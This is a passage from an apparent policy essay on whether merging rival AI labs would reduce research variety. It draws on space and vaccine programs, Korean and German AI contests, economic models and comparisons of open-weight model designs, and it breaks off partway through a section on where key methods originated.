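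The inspector general thinks NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. If NASA had been able to afford only one contract in 2014, it might easily have chosen Boeing, which it trusted more, and Americans would still be buying seats on Russian spacecraft. Six seats a year would cost up to $540 million. The two companies were attempting much the same thing, so the benefit of the second contract was protection against bad management. O'Rourke expected the same benefit from rival AI labs, and it doesn't require the labs to have different ideas.

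NASA paid for this protection in other ways too. In 2019, auditors criticised it for giving Boeing almost $300 million more than the fixed price, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing*. NASA justified the payment partly as a way to keep Boeing as a second provider, and the auditors complained that it hadn't let SpaceX propose a solution, according to GeekWire. A funder that insists on two suppliers has much less power to bargain with the weaker one. The two contracts are now worth over $8 billion, and a second spacecraft could be useful to the station for only about four more years.

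### Rival bureaus on one Soviet budget

The Soviet Moon effort is the usual example given against funding rival teams. Several design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, competed for the work. Sergei Korolev's bureau was developing the N1, a giant rocket for a Moon landing. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau wanted to send a crew around the Moon on its own rocket, later called Proton, and kept proposing a still larger rocket for a landing even after the government had chosen the N1.

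Korolev also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, who ran the country's leading rocket-engine bureau. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko favoured propellants that are poisonous but can be stored at normal temperatures, and he refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines. Its engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, compared with five on the American Saturn V. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 95 percent with five engines and only 74 percent with 30. The N1 could keep flying after losing a few engines, but a failing engine could also wreck its neighbours.

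To save time and money, the N1 program never built a stand for firing the complete first stage on the ground, so engineers discovered the stage's faults in flight. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed. The government suspended the program in 1974.

Splitting the work probably hurt the Soviet Moon program, but the comparison with NASA is unfair. The Soviet leadership approved a landing only in August 1964, three years after Kennedy proposed the American one, and spent less than the United States did. Korolev died in January 1966. The bureaus also weren't independent in the way that companies are. They all lobbied the same few leaders, and Chelomei, who employed Nikita Khrushchev's son, lost influence when Khrushchev fell in October 1964. A year later the government assigned the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon to Korolev's bureau but kept Chelomei's rocket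 to launch it.

For AI, the most relevant part of this case is how large a useful test has to be. One full-scale attempt at the Moon needed most of what the country was willing to spend, and in that situation two half-funded attempts can be worse than one. Rival labs would face the same problem if the smallest useful experiment took more chips than any of them had. The rivalry did produce Proton, which became the country's main heavy rocket for decades.

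### South Korea's elimination contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry chose five teams, lent them chips, and planned to cut the weakest at each stage until two remained.

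In January 2026 it eliminated two teams, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and then added the start-up Motif Technologies as a replacement through an extra selection round. In August it cut Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). The August decision was contentious because Motif's model had the best score on an international index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). 서's *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026) lists which team led each part of the evaluation.

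| Team | Score on the index | Parts of the evaluation it led | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | The index | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | None | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | A state agency's benchmark; expert users | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Outside experts; members of the public | Advanced |

The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four points of the total. Experts and users together awarded 60 points, and the ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on the experts' marks and 5 on the users'. The panels were small, with ten outside experts, 49 start-up heads and 185 members of the public.

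Whether the cut was a mistake depends on the program's aim. Usability was a fair thing to weigh if the aim was a model that Korean companies would use. But if the program was meant to catch up with the best in the world, the ministry dropped the team that had come closest, with a model ranked tenth globally and first outside the United States and China. Nine days after the cut, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months.

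The surviving teams are mostly building similar models. LG's co-head of research called a big increase in model size unavoidable, and SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Upstage differs mainly in where its model will be used, beginning with the web portal Daum, and in its work with a Korean chipmaker. The contest is much closer to NASA's two capsules than to Warp Speed's three technologies. The ministry can learn from it which team executes best, but little about whether another method would do better.

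The contest is also small. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won, or $30 million, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Each team's chips are equivalent to roughly 2,500 H100s, about one seven-hundredth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

In October the government decided to concentrate its money. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the companies and experts he consulted broadly agreed that giving competing teams a few more chips couldn't close the gap with frontier models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). A separate frontier program is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion would buy training data, and private investors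 would have to match the state's money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Ryu thinks it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies and hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models.

The original contest continues, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February. It first considered giving the frontier work to those finalists. Bae told the National Assembly that the ministry switched to an open call because handing more than 10,000 chips to companies already in the project would look like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). So Naver, Motif and other companies outside the final two can apply. Critics doubt that the country needs both programs. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty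 over sovereign model project*). The government will have 9.4 trillion won for AI next year, and industry figures want it to buy the finished models as well (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

The Korean government chose to concentrate resources before its own contest had finished, which is some evidence that a single funder narrows too soon. The evidence is fairly weak because the three teams used nearly the same method, so there was little variety to lose. Korea's reasoning also fits the case for pooling chips, at least for a country far behind the leaders.

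### Germany's search for other methods

Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, excludes incremental improvements to existing designs from its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge, according to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026). Applicants had to promise a tenfold improvement in at least one important measure, such as energy use, data efficiency or the ability to learn continuously.

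Ten teams from five countries started work in July 2026. Some are building world models for robots, and others want systems that adapt with every interaction or work directly on live sensor data. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text (SPRIND, 2026). Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, argues that copying what the leading labs did five years ago would leave Europe "five years behind".

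The money comes in three stages. Each of the ten teams gets up to €3 million, up to six then get €8 million each, and up to three get €15.5 million each:

10 × 3 + 6 × 8 + 3 × 15.5 = €124.5 million.

About 36 percent of this goes to teams that the jury will later drop, close to the share spent on testing in Nelson's three-prototype plan. At the price Korea pays for chips, €3 million would rent roughly a hundred B200s for half a year if a team spent it on nothing else. As with the Transformer, that may be enough for a first demonstration, but far too little to prove that a method works at full size. SPRIND promises to help the three winners raise €1 billion each in autumn 2028, and most of the real testing will come after that.

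SPRIND's jury has to compare projects as different as a robot's world model and a forecaster of sensor readings, after only about seven months of work. Korea's judges had an easier job because they could give four chatbots the same questions. If exactly one of SPRIND's ten ideas is right, a jury choosing at random would keep it through both cuts 30 percent of the time. A jury with an 80 percent chance of keeping it at each cut would keep it through both 64 percent of the time. Very different methods are hard to compare, and a funder that has to cut teams before they have clear results loses some of the benefit of variety.

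Dropped teams can look for other backers, and SPRIND encourages all teams to raise private money from the start. SPRIND's investment adviser, Johannes Otterbach, thinks Europe needs thirty bets like AMI Labs and now has three.

### Several paths in China

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that American companies have narrowed their search for general AI to large language models, while China funds several approaches at once. These include large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which acts in the physical world and learns from it continuously. Several prominent Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of general AI because they think the real world supplies limitless data and corrects a machine's mistakes. Their reasoning is close to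 LeCun's argument for world models.

These methods differ far more than the Korean teams' do, but a list of funded methods shows little about how the money is divided. A state can fund a dozen institutes while most of its chips go to one method. China's strongest systems so far are large language models from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which compete with each other and largely fund themselves. The state probably adds the most variety in fields like brain-inspired computing, where those companies see little to sell. CSET advises Washington to adopt several approaches and back them with national resources, which a government could do without merging any labs.

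### Why some programs kept their options

The programs that kept several approaches differ from those that settled on one early in how much a trial cost, how clear its results were, how many separate budgets funded the field, and whether a dropped approach could be revived.

| Program | Cost of one trial | Clarity of the test | Separate budgets | Return after being dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
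| Warp Speed | About $1.7 billion a vaccine | Very clear | Several companies and governments | Possible with other buyers |
| Commercial Crew | $2.6–4.2 billion a spacecraft | Clear, but only after years | NASA and the companies | Partial: the spaceplane later won a cargo contract |
| Soviet Moon effort | A launch of a full-size rocket | Clear, but very late | One | Through friends in the leadership |
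| Korean AI contest | About $30 million per team for six months | Disputed | The state and large companies | Open call for the frontier program |
| German AI contest | €3 million a team at first | Judges compare unlike methods | SPRIND and private investors | With private money |
| American fusion | From $3 million a year to $372 million | Clear only on large machines | One main budget, with others abroad | Rare, once staff had moved |
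| Civil reactors | A whole power station | Took decades | Several governments | Rare |
| Apollo's flight plan | Mostly calculation | Clear on paper | One | Not needed |

A clear test doesn't by itself favour either arrangement, since both Warp Speed and Apollo had one. NASA's engineers could compare flight plans before building anything, while the vaccine companies had to make the vaccines and wait for people to fall ill. AI researchers also have to build something and wait for results before they can compare approaches, but their results are much less clear.

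Abandoned approaches were more likely to survive when there was more than one funder. AstraZeneca sold its vaccine abroad without American approval, and tokamaks and thermal diffusion had also survived official neglect because someone else funded them. Where there was only one funder, an abandoned approach needed a patron or a change of rules to return. A merged AI program could run several teams and still be wrong about which to keep, so it would matter a good deal whether anyone outside it could still get chips.

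These cases can't show how often either arrangement works, because they are mostly famous. People write histories of Apollo and Warp Speed, and of a few famous failures like the N1, but hardly anyone writes about a contest that produced three mediocre designs. If we knew of 30 successes among programs with several approaches and 20 among programs with one, we still couldn't compare their success rates without knowing how many of each kind had failed. RAND's fifty or so case studies of military projects were a better sample than a list of famous successes, though they covered only one kind of customer.

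Even a complete list would be biased, because governments tend to pay for several approaches when they are frightened and have plenty of money, and both conditions help a program succeed whatever its design. Warp Speed was launched during a pandemic and had more than $10 billion. Congress kept cutting the budget for American fusion, which might have disappointed whether it funded one design or five.

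## Whether rival labs make different bets

Merging the AI labs would reduce the variety of research only if the labs now pursue different approaches. Nobody assigns different methods to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccine makers, so any variety has to come from the labs' own choices. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether competing research teams choose different approaches or similar ones. The answer depends largely on how the winner gets paid.

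### Why rivals might bunch together

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) gives the best-known argument that rival teams choose similar projects. In its model, two research teams each pick one project from a range. Projects in the middle are conventional and cheap, and those towards the ends are unusual and cost more. The closer together the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society uses only the better result, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing. But the team with the better result takes the whole prize, so each team cares a great deal about who wins.

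A team that picks a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that one team succeeds when the other fails. The rival gets part of this benefit, since it wins alone more often, but the team ignores that part when choosing. Competing teams therefore pick projects that are too similar.

In a hypothetical example, two labs can both use a conventional method with a 40 percent chance of success. They then succeed or fail together and split any prize. Alternatively, lab 1 can switch to an unusual method with an independent 20 percent chance of success.

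| Lab 1's choice | Chance that somebody succeeds | Lab 1's expected share of the prize | Lab 2's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional method | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Unusual method | 52% | 16% | 36% |

Lab 1 would improve the odds for everyone by switching, but nearly all the gain, and some of lab 1's own share, would go to lab 2. If the conventional method has a chance p, lab 1 will switch only when the unusual method's chance is above

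p / (2 − p),

which is 25 percent here. Society would gain from any chance above zero, if the two methods cost the same.

Labs have less reason to use the conventional method as more of them adopt it, because each gets a smaller share of the prize. If five labs were all using it, one would switch to any alternative with more than about a 12 percent chance of success. Copying also encourages switching, because a lab whose own method fails still has something to fall back on. If that lab can copy its rival's success and keep a quarter of the prize, lab 1 needs only an 18 percent chance of success to switch. But easy copying also tempts labs to let others do the work.

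Dasgupta and Maskin also find that rivals often take too much risk. In their example, one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 on a scale of quality. The other team can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. If the prize equals the quality of the winning result, choosing the wider range raises the average winning quality from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain of 0.22. The gambling team's expected prize rises by 0.28, because its rival's expected prize falls by 0.06. The team would therefore pay more for the gamble than it is worth to society.

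An economist weighing costs against benefits would call that gamble wasteful. But it improves the best result, so it counts in favour of rival labs on the narrower question of who reaches capable AI sooner. The finding that rivals overspend also counts in their favour, because the extra spending makes technology advance faster than is worth the money. Only the finding about similar projects helps the case for a merger.

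### Why rivals might spread out

Competition can also lead firms to pursue different approaches. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) opens with the US government's 1998 decision to block a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Defense Department paid for most of the research, so officials worried less about spending than about losing a different approach.

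In Letina's model, several firms face a list of approaches that differ in cost. Only one will work, and each is equally likely to be the one. Suppose there are ten approaches, and the new technology earns a lab $100 billion if no other lab has it, $30 billion if two labs have it and $10 billion if three do. Each approach has a one-in-ten chance of working, so trying it is worth an average of $10 billion to a lab that does so alone, $3 billion to each of two labs and $1 billion to each of three. Three labs will therefore pursue an approach that costs less than $1 billion, two will pursue one that costs between $1 billion and $3 billion, and only one will pursue an approach that costs between $3 billion and $10 billion. Labs duplicate the cheaper approaches, and none tries an approach that costs more than $10 billion.

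Fiercer competition reduces the duplication. If two labs sharing a technology earned only $10 billion each because they undercut each other's prices, no lab would join a rival on an approach costing more than $1 billion. Letina finds that fiercer competition also increases variety, presumably because it lowers what firms earn from the old technology and so makes a new one more attractive. Letina also finds that a merger reduces both variety and duplication, unless it makes the firms more efficient. A merger of AI labs would probably bring some efficiency by pooling chips, so this result is weaker evidence against such a merger than it first appears.

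Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study which problems researchers choose, rather than which method they try on a given problem. In one example, a valuable problem is worth 3 and a lesser one is worth 1. One researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. Both will choose the valuable problem, because each can expect 0.75 from working on it together and only 0.375 from working alone on the lesser one. Over two periods, they would do slightly better together by taking one problem each in the first, with a total expected value of 2.55 instead of 2.50.

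That loss is tiny, but in a larger version of the model, where researchers don't move to new problems afterwards, the best allocation can be worth about 20 percent more than the competitive one. The authors expect the loss to be much larger when researchers do move on. AI looks crowded in a similar way. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a review of ten open models from early 2026, calls coding agents the main theme of the year. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds a similar pull towards easy but less valuable inventions, which is close to Tworek's complaint about the big labs.

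Merging rival firms doesn't necessarily reduce crowding into the same projects. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar find in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* that a merger can shift money from the most profitable project to a neglected one. This shift helps consumers in some markets and hurts them in others.

None of these models compares rival labs with a single government program. Dasgupta and Maskin compare two competing teams with a planner who chooses projects for the same two teams. The planner does better because it keeps both teams and gives them different projects. If a merger closed one of the teams, the result wouldn't apply. So the theory is a reasonable argument for a program that deliberately gives its teams different methods, but a poor one for a program with a single plan.

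### What the published designs share

The best public evidence on AI comes from models with released weights, because anyone can examine how they work. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared dozens of them and was struck by how little their basic structure had changed since GPT-2 in 2019.

Nearly all of the rival labs' language models are Transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, and a second block then processes each token separately.

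Most large models now build the second block as a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many smaller blocks for each token. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese lab released in December 2024, has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses nine at a time, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are used per token. This design lets the model store a great deal without becoming expensive to run.

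Two rivals adopted nearly all of DeepSeek V3's design. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is basically a larger V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads. Mistral 3 Large, from France's Mistral, has V3's architecture with half as many experts, each twice as big. Mistral probably trained it from scratch, because it uses the company's own method of splitting text into tokens. In February 2026, Zhipu also used DeepSeek's attention methods in GLM-5.

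American labs have published less, but the designs they have published look similar to those of other labs. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, has much the same components as a Qwen3 model of similar size, but it is wider and has 24 layers instead of 48. Raschka also thinks xAI's Grok 2.5, which was the company's main product a year before its open release, looks fairly standard.

The next table uses Raschka's comparisons and his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which covers 102 models. The figures for Kimi K3 come from 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese-language article on how Moonshot trained the model.

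| Model | Total weights | Share used per token | How attention works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 5.5% | Full, with compressed memory |
| MiniMax-M2, autumn 2025 | 230 billion | 4.4% | Full |
| Mistral 3 Large, December 2025 | 673 billion | 5.8% | Full, with compressed memory |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 1 trillion | 3.2% | Full, with compressed memory |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion | 5.4% | Compressed memory, and skips some earlier tokens |
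| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | 397 billion | 4.3% | Mostly a running summary, with some full layers |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia), March 2026 | 120 billion | 10% | Mostly a running summary, with a few full layers |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% | Mostly a running summary, with some full layers |

All eight models use a mixture of experts, and all but one use between 3 and 6 percent of their weights at a time. A lab that wanted to test whether this is the right way to build a large model would have very few rivals with a different design to compare against.

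### Where the designs differ

The labs do disagree about attention. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a document twice as long needs about four times the work. Some models limit each token to a window of recent ones. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a 256,000-token document needs dozens of times fewer comparisons, but a token in that layer can't draw on anything further back. Others use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. The summary loses some detail, and for years linear attention reduced accuracy too much for any leading open model to use it.

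MiniMax used a linear method in its M1 model in June 2025, then returned to full attention in M2. Its researchers said that the linear version had seemed fine on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and long conversations. A director who saw only that result might well have ended work on linear methods. But Alibaba published its own linear method in September, and in October Moonshot released a small model, Kimi Linear, that used a different method from MiniMax's. Alibaba moved its method into its main line of models with Qwen3.5. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot's K3 as Kimi Linear enlarged from 48 billion weights to 2.8 trillion.

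This is a good example of rival labs making different bets and learning from them, and it took less than a year. It also cost relatively little, because Moonshot tested the idea on a model about one-sixtieth the size of K3. But the labs could all read each other's reports, so the example is better evidence about open research than about secretive rivals.

Labs also disagree on smaller design choices. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a fairly new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), when most labs used the older AdamW. No one is known to have used Muon before on a finished model that large. DeepSeek and Moonshot have found different ways to improve how information passes between layers. Moonshot's method adds about 4 percent to the cost of training and improves results a little. K3 also has no explicit signal for each token's position, which is unusual in a model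 this strong.

Most of these changes make a model cheaper to run. Raschka sees the same aim in K3, Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek V4. The changes reflect real disagreements among engineers, but the labs are still making the same bet on large networks that learn mostly by predicting text, the assumption that LeCun rejects. If he is right, some labs' use of linear attention won't help much.

### What a published design leaves out

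Outsiders can't tell from a model's architecture how the lab trained it, and training matters a great deal. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, without changing its architecture. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next has the same architecture as an earlier general model, but extra training let it beat much larger models at coding. Raschka thinks a lot of the "secret sauce" is now in training. This includes reinforcement learning, where labs could be using very different tasks and scoring rules without outsiders noticing.

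Even companies that release their weights keep some of this private. Moonshot published a detailed technical report on K3 but didn't disclose how many chips it used for the main training run, how many tokens it trained on, or how long the run took, according to 华尔街见闻.

The open models also trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the strongest open model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. Because the gap is so short, the leaders' closed models probably aren't built on a wholly different principle from the open ones, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each have a method that the others lack. Outsiders can't check, because none of the three publishes the design of its best model.

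### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can also compare closed models by their answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

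Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Some of this similarity comes from the questions. If the official answer is wrong, or a question is badly worded, good models will tend to be marked wrong in the same way. The labs also train on much of the same public text, and some train on each other's answers. Still, the results suggest that when one lab's model fails at a task, another lab's model is a poor backup. The results are weaker evidence about how similar the labs' research is, since two labs could use quite different training methods and end up with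 the same misconception from the same web pages.

### How much a lab's own methods matter

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its maker's own methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and fitted the equation

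ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where further gains are harder. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. They estimated b at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

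Across all the models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in scores, and the developer explained about 14 percent (up to 18 percent in the overall estimates). Shared progress explained rather less, and nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. So developers' proprietary methods account for some of the differences, but compute accounts for more.

The results differ for frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first year, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds.

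| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The company's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

They attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company is likely to keep a lead without more compute.

This finding gives some support to the case for a merger. But compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while a merger would give the leading lab about 3.5 times as much. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, that adds 0.43 to the log-odds, enough to raise GPT-4.5's score from 84.6 to about 89 percent. Compute had a weaker effect among the larger half of models from major developers, and the same calculation there gives about 88 percent. Either gain would be useful, but much smaller than the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

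The frontier result also depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, ten times Berg and Ho's figure for Grok 3. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much as the estimate, and b stayed the same, more compute would account for 2.1 of the gain in log-odds instead of 2.9. That would still be the largest part, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute remained the main driver when they left out all the models with estimates from this website.

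They found similar results at the frontier on a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems. But they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning. When they added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Most leading models of late 2026 reason at length, so the study covers an older kind of model, and a lab's own methods may well matter more now.

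The leading labs are also hard to tell apart in the data. Compared with small developers, OpenAI gets an estimated 10 times as much out of its compute, Anthropic about 9 times and xAI about 13 times. But OpenAI's figure is uncertain by a factor of more than seven in either direction, and none of the three advantages is statistically significant. The estimates of variation within companies are more reliable. For the main developers, a model near the top of the range uses its compute about 41 times better than one near the bottom, after allowing for who made it and when. Luck doesn't explain the whole gap, since some of these models had specialised purposes, but labs apparently can't repeat their best results at will.

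Most importantly, the study measures lasting advantages, and labs can do different research without gaining one. If a lab invents a better method and everyone copies it within months, most of the gain will appear as shared progress. If two labs reach the same score by different routes, the equation gives them the same advantage. One would therefore expect a small developer effect whether the labs all did the same research or did different research and learned from each other quickly.

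### The research that nobody sees

A lab's products can hide the research bets it is making. In January 2026 Moonshot's main model, Kimi K2.5, was still an enlarged DeepSeek V3, but the company was already developing its own design, which became K3 six months later. Outsiders knew this only because Moonshot had published Kimi Linear. A closed lab could be running several projects like this, and its next two products might look just like its rivals'.

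Secret projects can also hide duplication. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians notice when several people make the same discovery, but rarely record the people who tried and failed. The number of repeated discoveries therefore understates the amount of repeated work. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that competing teams often have to repeat each other's intermediate steps, because each team hides its partial results.

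Successes become known more easily than failures. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimated that, by the end of 1947, about 25 organisations could have built one if they had known it was possible. When one AI lab releases a model with a new ability, its rivals likewise learn that the problem can be solved and no longer have to wonder whether to try, but they get no such clue when an experiment fails.

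Outsiders have the strongest evidence of duplicated work in the final training runs, since the finished models are so alike. But if five labs shared one run, as in Forethought's mixed form, they would save only about 8 percent of their research compute.

The overlap in the other nine-tenths of their research is mostly guesswork. If a share x of this remaining work is identical at all five labs, the duplicate share of their combined research compute is

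0.077 + 0.72x.

| Overlap in the remaining work (x) | Duplicate share of all research compute |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One-fifth | 22% |
| Half | 44% |
| Four-fifths | 66% |

An overlap between a fifth and a half seems plausible. The labs read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use many of the same components, so they must often test the same ideas. But within a couple of years the open labs have disagreed about attention, optimisers and the links between layers, and it would be odd if the closed labs agreed about everything. The range is a guess, and no public data rules out a figure well outside it.

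To settle how much of their work is duplicated, the labs could give a trusted outsider their lists of abandoned experiments from a single year. The outsider would only have to count the experiments that appear on more than one list. Until somebody does this, there isn't enough evidence to claim either that most of the labs' work is duplicated or that little of it is.

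## Which organisations originated the key innovations

Unlike the labs' failed experiments, most of the successful methods in today's language models appear in dated, signed papers. Those papers show roughly where the ideas came from and how long rivals took to use them. If one or two organisations had produced nearly everything, a merger that kept their researchers would lose little. A merger would be riskier if the ideas came from many places, or if they went unused until someone elsewhere took them up.

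### Sixteen methods and their first users

The table's last column gives the time from publication to the first prominent use by a different organisation, a rough measure of adoption lag. Barnett (2025) dates many of these methods in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and Raschka traces several of the newest ones.

| Method and what it does | Who published it first | Who first used it at scale | Months until another organisation used it |
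|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: weighs every word of a text when processing one of them | Université de Montréal, September 2014 | Google's translation service, 2016 | 24 (Google) |
| Mixture of experts: uses a few parts of a big network for each token | Google, January 2017 | Google, 2020 | 53 (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Transformer: builds the whole network around attention | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI and Google, 2018 | 12 (OpenAI) |
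| Learning from human feedback: rewards the answers people prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | OpenAI, January 2022 | 58 (Anthropic) |
| Scaling laws: predict a model's error from its size, data and compute | OpenAI, January 2020 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 23 (DeepMind) |
| Linear attention: keeps a running summary of the text | Idiap and EPFL in Switzerland, June 2020 | MiniMax, 2025 | About 55 (MiniMax) |
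| Rotary position embedding: marks word order by rotating vectors | Zhuiyi Technology, China, February 2021 | Google, April 2022 | 14 (Google) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting: gets a model to write out its steps | Google, January 2022 | Google, 2022 | 0 (Google also tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3) |
| Corrected scaling laws: call for much more data per weight | DeepMind, March 2022 | DeepMind, March 2022 | 11 (Meta) |
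| Grouped-query attention: shares stored data between attention heads | Google, May 2023 | Meta, July 2023 | 2 (Meta) |
| Multi-token prediction: trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 8 (DeepSeek) |
| Latent attention: compresses the stored data | DeepSeek, May 2024 | DeepSeek, May 2024 | 14 (Moonshot) |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning: rewards right answers after long working | OpenAI, September 2024 | OpenAI, September 2024 | 4 (DeepSeek) |
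| Muon: adjusts the weights more efficiently during training | Keller Jordan and collaborators, December 2024 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 7 (Moonshot) |
| Gated DeltaNet: a more accurate linear attention | MIT and Nvidia, December 2024 | Alibaba, September 2025 | 9 (Alibaba) |
| DeepSeek sparse attention: compares a token with selected earlier ones | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | 5 (Zhipu) |

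Which organisation came first is often debatable. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and a Baidu team reported regular scaling curves in December 2017, two years before OpenAI did. The table lists the organisation whose version later labs built on.

Attention came from a university. Earlier translation programs squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before they began to translate, so they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program look back at every word instead. It gives each word j a score s_j, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the words' vectors v_j:

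w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k), and output = Σ w_j v_j.

An earlier program that used attention still read sentences one word at a time. In 2017 eight researchers at Google dropped the word-by-word reading and kept only the attention, which let chips process all the words at once. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, on one machine with eight chips. Training GPT-4 took about half a million times as many.

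The scaling laws needed a second lab to correct them. The compute for a pretraining run is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

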